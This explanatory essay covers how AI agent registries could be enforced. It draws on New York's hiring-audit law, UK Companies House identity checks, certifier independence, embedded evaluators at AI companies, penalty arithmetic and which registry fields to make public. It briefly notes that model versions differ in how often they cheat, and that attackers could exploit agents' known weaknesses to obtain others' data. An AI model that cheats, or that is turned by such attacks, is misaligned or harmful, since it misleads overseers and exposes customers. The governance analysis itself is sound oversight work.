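The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department relied on complaints, which was a poor fit for hiring software because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

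The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditors' independence or the data they used. The department could have used its workbook for these reviews and consulted the city's technology office, but did neither. It had taken the 32 names from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled, so it was checking only employers that had already published something.

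According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems fully. It said its resources were limited and it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, because a regulator that waits for complaints will not see much evidence of violations.

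It is unclear whether the department could investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no such power, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. A registry law should state this power explicitly.

The department may be more active now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

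#### What outsiders could do

The public did useful work under this law, but it took a great deal of time. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had to search employers' and auditors' websites one by one. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one.

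The researchers also found that many applicants had not stated their race or sex. Tools that appeared to pass the 0.8 test could often have failed if the audit had included those people. An outsider can notice this gap in a published audit, but only the employer and its supplier have the data to fill it.

A registry could prevent much of this by keeping all entries and their old versions in one place. It could also require a short filing from any company that uses an agent close to the legal boundary and considers it exempt. The authority could then challenge that decision. New York's regulator could not challenge such decisions when it didn't know employers had made them.

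### When a registry starts to check

The UK's company registry, Companies House, used to record most of what companies sent it without checking it. This made it easy to set up a company under a false name or at a stranger's address. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) links about half of the register's abuse to fraud and another quarter to illicit finance, such as money laundering. A 2023 law gave the registry powers to question and reject filings, remove false information and share data with the police.

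Since 18 November 2025, new company directors have had to prove their identity before taking office. Existing directors had up to a year, depending on when their company's annual statement was due. The rule also covers people who own or control a large part of a company.

After a year, around 90% of live UK companies had complied with identity checks and the registry had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts compliance on 11 November at exactly 88.1%, with another 11.4% of companies on a route to compliance or enforcement.

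Many people waited until the second half of the year. At the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had told the registry that they had verified their identity, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). A registry of agents should expect a similar rush before its deadline and hire enough staff to handle it.

The new rule also seems to have prompted companies to update their directors or close. In the week before it took effect, the registry accepted 68% more changes of director than in the same period in 2024. Over the next four and a half months, applications to close a company were 24% higher than a year earlier. Some of these companies may have been fronts for crime, but others were probably dormant.

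An identity check proves that a director is a real person, not that the company's filings are true. For the retailer's entry, it would show that Marta Silva exists and can answer for the refund agent, but not that the refund limit is €200. The UK National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* describes an ongoing study of whether the reforms have made the register more reliable.

Companies House gets other evidence by comparing its records with other organisations' records. It joined the National Fraud Database in September 2026, according to *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database* (Liang, 2026).

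It also relies on private firms to check identities. By the end of March 2026, these firms had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total. The registry lists complicity by such firms among the common forms of abuse. It had removed 56 firms from its list and suspended another 74, and it publishes their names. An agent registry that delegated checks to certifiers would need the same power over them, and enough staff to use it.

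### Checkers that companies pay

Certifiers may have technical skills that a public office cannot afford, but they have reason to please their clients. The U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act addresses only part of this problem, because its independence test bars only certifiers that a single provider or platform owns, controls or mostly funds.

A certifier with ten clients that each provide 10% of its revenue would pass this test, although it depends entirely on the industry it judges. A certifier that gets 49% of its revenue from a single client would also pass. Ten providers could apparently jointly own a certifier, as long as none of them controlled it. The draft also doesn't stop a provider from shopping around for the most lenient certifier.

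A public registrar can lack independence too. In Tech Policy Press, the law professor Ellen Goodman warns that the bill may rely too much on the FTC's independence, since the Supreme Court in 2026 upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. A provider with White House connections might then find it easier to register than its rivals do.

A better rule would stop clients from choosing and paying their own certifiers. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which companies and outside auditors reported false data. One of these studies, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and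 the factories they audited reduced pollution. Judging an agent is harder than measuring smoke, but certifiers chosen and paid by their clients have similar financial incentives.

The law also has to specify what a certifier must examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the city had failed to create an effective auditing regime. For agents, the minimum examination could include exporting the account's rights and testing each limit live.

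#### California's register of auditors

California will register AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits covered by the law.

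The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. An auditor might then have to meet different requirements in different states. That is a drawback, but waiting has one too, because companies already sell AI audits and clients have little way to tell good auditors from bad ones. OpenAI supported both laws.

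The definition of a covered audit may cause more trouble. Such an audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could meet this definition by confirming that the retailer has a procedure for reviewing refusals, without checking whether anyone follows it. Registration would at least let the state exclude an auditor who repeatedly missed such failures.

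#### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some outside evaluators now have much better access than a typical certifier. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, an evaluation organisation, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

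OpenAI announced a different arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI therefore has more organisations looking at it, while METR's access at Anthropic seems to be broader. OpenAI's right to redact also looks wider, since a company can treat a lot of information as confidential. A delay could matter almost as much as a redaction, because a warning about a model is less useful after the company has replaced that model. It is too early to know how either company will use these rights.

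The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners have access to a bank by law, whereas the AI companies granted access themselves. The registry authority should receive every certifier's report without redactions. The public version should mark each redaction and give the reason for it, so readers can see how much is missing.

These evaluators study AI developers, so they are unlikely to notice that a retailer's refund account can open every customer's orders. Putting experts inside every deployer would cost far too much, but it might be worthwhile at a bank that runs thousands of agents.

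### Platforms, payment companies and public auditors

Under the AI AGENT Act, a platform could refuse any agent whose provider had not registered. This is the easiest check to run, because software can do it each time an agent connects. However, the FTC could not make platforms turn an agent away. It could only remove the provider from its list, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*.

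Platforms may also be too eager to refuse agents that compete with their own. The draft would let a provider appeal to the FTC, and would require a platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds to give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. It is safer for platforms to check only whether an agent is registered and within its limits. They could report other concerns to the authority.

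A British register of foreign companies that own property shows how powerful it can be to refuse transactions by unregistered companies. According to Companies House, an unregistered company can no longer easily sell, lease or borrow against its land. By March 2026, 33,100 companies had registered. Inspectors don't have to find the others, because the rule affects them when they try to make one of these transactions.

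Payment companies could do the same for agents that spend money. But an agent that ranks applicants inside one company may never use a platform or make a payment. Sector regulators are better placed to check such agents, since they can demand records and already know how the business works. A registry office would have to cover agents that no sector regulator supervises, possibly including the retailer's.

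Auditors general are most useful as a check on these authorities. The Comptroller exposed the weakness of New York's reviews, and auditors in Washington and The Hague found AI systems missing from official lists. A later state audit criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). But auditors general usually can't inspect private companies, and agencies can reject their advice.

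### How many inspectors, and how large a penalty?

Suppose a registry has 10,000 entries and 20 inspectors, who each complete 50 inspections a year. Together they inspect 1,000 entries a year, a tenth of the registry. With 220 working days a year, each inspector has 4.4 days per inspection. If an inspection instead takes two people three days, the same staff can complete only about 730 a year.

If an inspector costs €100,000 a year with overheads, the total is €2 million. An annual fee of €200 per entry would cover it.

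The penalty has to make up for the fact that most false entries will escape inspection in any given year. Suppose the retailer's entry says that staff review 50 refusals a day, but the retailer has secretly stopped the reviews. At two minutes each, they took about 600 hours a year, so the retailer saves roughly €20,000. Honest filing is cheaper only if:

penalty > annual saving ÷ (chance of inspection × chance that inspectors notice)

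With a 10% chance of inspection and inspectors who always notice, the penalty must exceed €200,000. The result changes a great deal with the quality of the inspection:

| Chance of inspection in a year | Chance that inspectors notice | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | €200,000 |
| 10% | 50% | €400,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 17 | €3.4 million |
| 40% | 50% | €100,000 |

The third row assumes that inspectors do as badly as New York's, who reported one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The last row assumes that cross-matching directs inspectors to suspicious entries. Better targeting and training can therefore encourage honesty as effectively as a much larger fine.

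The formula assumes that the retailer thinks only about money and knows its chance of being caught. Real managers may also fear bad publicity, or be too optimistic to worry about inspections. The formula is still useful for identifying penalties that are far too small to deter. In September 2026, courts fined three British directors in the first cases the Insolvency Service brought over identity verification. The fines, which also covered a late company filing, ranged from £80 to £307 before costs, according to the agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty from the largest fine would be about £31.

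One of these directors verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before she was due in court. The prospect of a conviction probably influenced her more than the fine. Directors can also be banned from running a company. In one three-month period, courts convicted 360 directors of filing offences and 23 directors were banned, according to Young (2026), *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says*.

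A registry could similarly suspend a deployment's number, so that payment companies and platforms would refuse the agent until the deployer corrected the entry. Deployers that gain the most from their agents would lose the most from a suspension. Suspension would also be effective against a small company that could never pay €200,000.

The penalty for not registering must be higher still. Inspectors choose most of their visits from the register, so a dishonest deployer would otherwise do better to stay off it than to file a false entry. If an unregistered agent has a 3% chance of discovery in a year, the same €20,000 saving requires a penalty of about €670,000.

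Penalties this large should apply only to false answers that the deployer knew were false or could easily have checked. A deployer should pay nothing if it finds its own mistake and corrects it promptly, or if it truthfully answers "not known". If companies had to pay heavily for honest mistakes, they would stop looking for them.

### Public, counterparty and regulator-only fields

Attackers could search a fully public register for agents that pay out money without human approval, then target those built on a model with a known weakness. But a secret register would shut out people like the researchers who found the 32 companies that New York's regulator reviewed.

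The British register of foreign property owners handles a similar conflict by making only some of its information public. Anyone can search it, and people have done so more than four million times. It does not publish most details of trusts (arrangements for holding property on someone else's behalf), but it can give them to the police and the tax authority. Since August 2025, other people have been able to apply to see these details if they meet certain conditions.

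An agent registry needs another level for counterparties, the businesses that an agent is dealing with. A courier has to know whether an agent may order a delivery, but has no reason to see the agent's security tests. The fourteen fields could be divided like this:

| Field | Anyone can see | Counterparties can also see | Only the authority can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Registry number | How to verify the agent's certificate | Nothing more |
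| Organisation and owner | Legal name, address for complaints | Duty line | Name of the owner |
| Purpose | All of it | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| People affected | Groups, countries, rough numbers | Nothing more | Exact numbers |
| Model, version and provider | Provider, and versions no longer in use | Nothing more | Current version |
| Permissions | Kinds of action, such as "pays refunds" | Whether a particular request is allowed | All limits |
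| Credentials and accounts | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| Other agents | Whether other companies' agents take part | Numbers of agents involved in the transaction | Full list |
| Human approval | Which decisions people check, and the overrule rate | Nothing more | Number of cases and time per check |
| Evaluation | Date, tester, and whether the agent has changed since | Nothing more | Methods and failures |
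| Incidents | Serious incidents, once the deployer has fixed the cause | Urgent warnings that affect them | All reports, immediately |
| Logs | How long the deployer keeps them | Nothing more | Events recorded and where they are |
| Stopping | Date of the last test | Nothing more | Method and result |
| Dates | All of them | Nothing more | Nothing more |

Some of these choices are debatable, such as whether to publish the current model version. Publishing it would help researchers, since versions with similar names can differ greatly in how often they cheat, but attackers could also use it to choose which known tricks to try. Publishing a version only after the deployer has replaced it would give researchers a history, but it would come too late to warn anyone about the agent now in use.

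Hiding the results of security tests also has a drawback, because customers might want to know that 3 of 500 attempts to obtain someone else's data succeeded. But a deployer that had to publish every failure would have a reason to run easier tests, just as New York's employers had a reason to withhold bad audits. The authority should be able to publish a result when the risk is serious and the deployer refuses to fix it.

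Deployers will also ask to hide fields as trade secrets. A rival could work out how busy a retailer is from its agent's monthly conversation count, so the public entry could say "1 to 2 million" where the authority sees 1.2 million. The agent's purpose should stay public, because customers already deal with the agent and a retailer that can't say publicly what the agent decides has a poor case for using it. The authority should rule on each request separately and give every exemption an end date. The US tax authority classed more than half of its AI uses as sensitive or exempt research, which shows how widely such exemptions can be used.

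Journalists and researchers should be able to apply to see some of the hidden fields, as they can for British trust data. A researcher comparing overrule rates, for example, could receive the number of cases behind each rate without the deployers' names.

Counterparties can rely on an agent's limits without seeing them. A payment company can ask the registry whether a refund of €180 is allowed and get a yes or no. But someone who could ask freely would find any limit below €1,000 in about ten questions, by halving the range each time. The registry should therefore answer only about requests the agent has signed, and record who asks.

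The regulator-only fields would still be valuable to anyone who broke into the registry. Leaving the most dangerous field, the list of accounts, with the deployer could reduce the damage. The registry would store only a hash of the list, calculated with random characters added so that nobody could guess the list by trial and error. An inspector could then demand the list and check it against the hash to confirm that the deployer had not rewritten it. However, officials could no longer search all entries for accounts with excessive rights.
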